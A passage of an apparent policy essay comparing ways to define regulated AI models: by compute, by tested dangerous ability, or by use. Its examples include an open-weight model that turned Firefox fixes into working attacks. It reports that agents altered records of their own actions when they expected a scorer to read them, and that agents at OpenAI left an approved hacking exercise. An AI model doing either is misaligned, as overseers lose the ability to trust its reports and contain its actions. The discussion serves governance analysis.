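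Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after a closed model with the same score. Results on private benchmarks are a reason to be cautious about such short gaps, since developers may prepare their models for well-known public tests. The blogger thezvi wrote in *On Kimi K3* that the previous Kimi model probably did better on benchmarks than in practice, and estimated that it was about six months behind. It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI's estimate for hacking has narrowed from 6–10 months, but Epoch AI's estimate for general ability was three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

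These figures describe companies that trail the leaders but have enough money to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. A university group that had to train its own model would lag much further behind, but it can download Moonshot's model or use a smaller one. On the index that Tom's Hardware cites, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leading model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below it.

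A lead of four to seven months is useful, but most legal timetables are slower. Under Ball's draft, a developer might not have to publish its safety framework until about 18 months after it passed the spending threshold. The FRONTIER Act's summaries of internal risks are normally due every three months, so even they could arrive halfway through a six-month lead. Pilz and colleagues want governments to use this period to learn from the largest developers about new dangers and prepare defences, which requires the information to arrive within weeks.

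A model that lags behind the frontier can still do damage. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. This worked for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A regulator watching only the leading developers might have learned of this ability half a year earlier, but it would have had no power over the model that made it available to everyone.

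### Sorting by tested ability

Testing what a model can do would avoid the need for proxies such as compute and reach. Maldonado objects to compute thresholds partly because two models with identical abilities can face different rules, depending on how their developers trained them. A definition based on dangerous abilities would treat both alike. Whether such a definition could work depends largely on who tests the models and when.

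Governments already do some of this testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 and judged it probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, though significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. CAISI could download that model, but testing a model that exists only inside a company requires an invitation or legal authority. For METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in free computing credits from the company, but they still had to delegate much of the reading to unreliable AI agents.

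No agency could evaluate every model. Caputo expects the EU's AI Office to use the compute threshold in practice to decide which general-purpose models to evaluate, whatever the Act says about capabilities. A voluntary American scheme has a narrower gap. It reviews certain closed models for hacking risks but did not cover open ones as of August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

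Testing just before release is too late for risks that arise inside the company, and testing too early misses abilities that appear later in training. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, so more testing without better isolation could increase the danger. A test result can also go out of date if someone connects the unchanged model to better tools or lets it work with other agents.

The test result also depends on the tester's budget. Reasoning models do better on many tasks the more someone spends running them, as *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* explains. GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks cost about $1,000 each, so a tester who stopped at $100 might have found nothing and classified the model as safe. A legal definition would need to set a minimum budget, and probably a higher one for abilities that a wealthy attacker would pay for.

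Models may also interfere with the evidence. METR found that the agents had altered the record of their own actions, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. They did so because they expected a scorer to read the transcripts.

The Hugging Face investigation gives some support to Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry that developers would avoid looking for dangers. METR says it knew a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI could choose whether to let METR in. Such an invitation would be harder to justify to shareholders if finding a dangerous ability also brought heavier legal duties.

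One way around this is to use a compute or spending threshold to decide which developers must submit to testing, and the test results to decide which of them have heavier duties. A developer couldn't avoid those duties by not testing, but it could still test badly, so the law would have to let someone else run or check the tests. Bommasani and colleagues suggest a similar approach that keeps compute as a first filter. Under either approach, nobody would be required to test a dangerous model from a developer below the threshold.

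A fixed test score would soon be useless, though the definition could be updated. On the science test that Roodman and Bye used as their example, Kimi K3.1 Pro and five other recent models all score between 91.7% and 96.1%, according to IT之家, so the test hardly distinguishes them. On ExploitGym, the five models with results score from 15.0% (GLM-5.3) to 42.4% (GPT-6 Astra). That test is more informative now but will presumably saturate too. The private firm Artificial Analysis changes its general index so often that Raschka had to freeze an old version to compare models over time.

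Regular updates by CAISI, as Maldonado proposes, would be faster than waiting for a legislature, but they would give developers less certainty, as a moving compute threshold would. A delay of a few months before each change took effect would help developers plan, but it would leave some newly recognised dangers outside the law for about as long as open-weight models take to catch up.

### Sorting by use

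Another approach focuses regulation more on what people do with a model than on who built it. *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) compares experienced drivers taking large Ford pickup trucks through a city street at 10 miles an hour with teenagers driving small Fiats at 90. The Fiats are more dangerous even though the trucks are more powerful. Similarly, a small model that helps make medical decisions could do more harm than a huge one that stays in a research laboratory.

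They would look especially at whether a model's training data suits its purpose. A model that learned mostly from the medical literature of North American hospitals may give poor advice in a rural clinic in sub-Saharan Africa, whatever its size, and later fine-tuning may not fully correct this. Developers would disclose what their data covered and how old it was. An industry body or CAISI would then rate each model by the uses it was fit for, much as the American video game industry rates games by age.

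Regulating how AI is used works well for many ordinary harms, and it handles open-weight models better than compute or reach thresholds do. A rule about automated customer support could apply to Airbnb no matter who trained the model or how many copies of it existed. A rule about hiring could apply to each employer that screened applicants with AI, though regulators would need some way to notice when many employers were making the same mistakes.

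The main objection, which Frazier and Reddie acknowledge, is uncertainty about when and how a company may use a given model. They think clear principles and standard procedures would reduce this uncertainty over time, as they did for video games. This is harder for general-purpose models because a game has one set of contents to rate, while people may use the same chatbot for tutoring and programming, and find new uses without telling the developer. Such rules can also create paperwork for many businesses. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's example, a small firm might need an impact assessment to advertise a job.

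Rules about use also depend on a person choosing the use. At OpenAI, the approved use was a closed hacking exercise, but the agents left it. A rule could have required better isolation for such exercises, but that rule would govern how developers handle powerful models, so lawmakers would again have to decide which developers it covered. Frazier and Reddie would still keep compute thresholds as one possible trigger for a closer look at a model's training data and intended uses, provided that compute was not the main basis for regulation.
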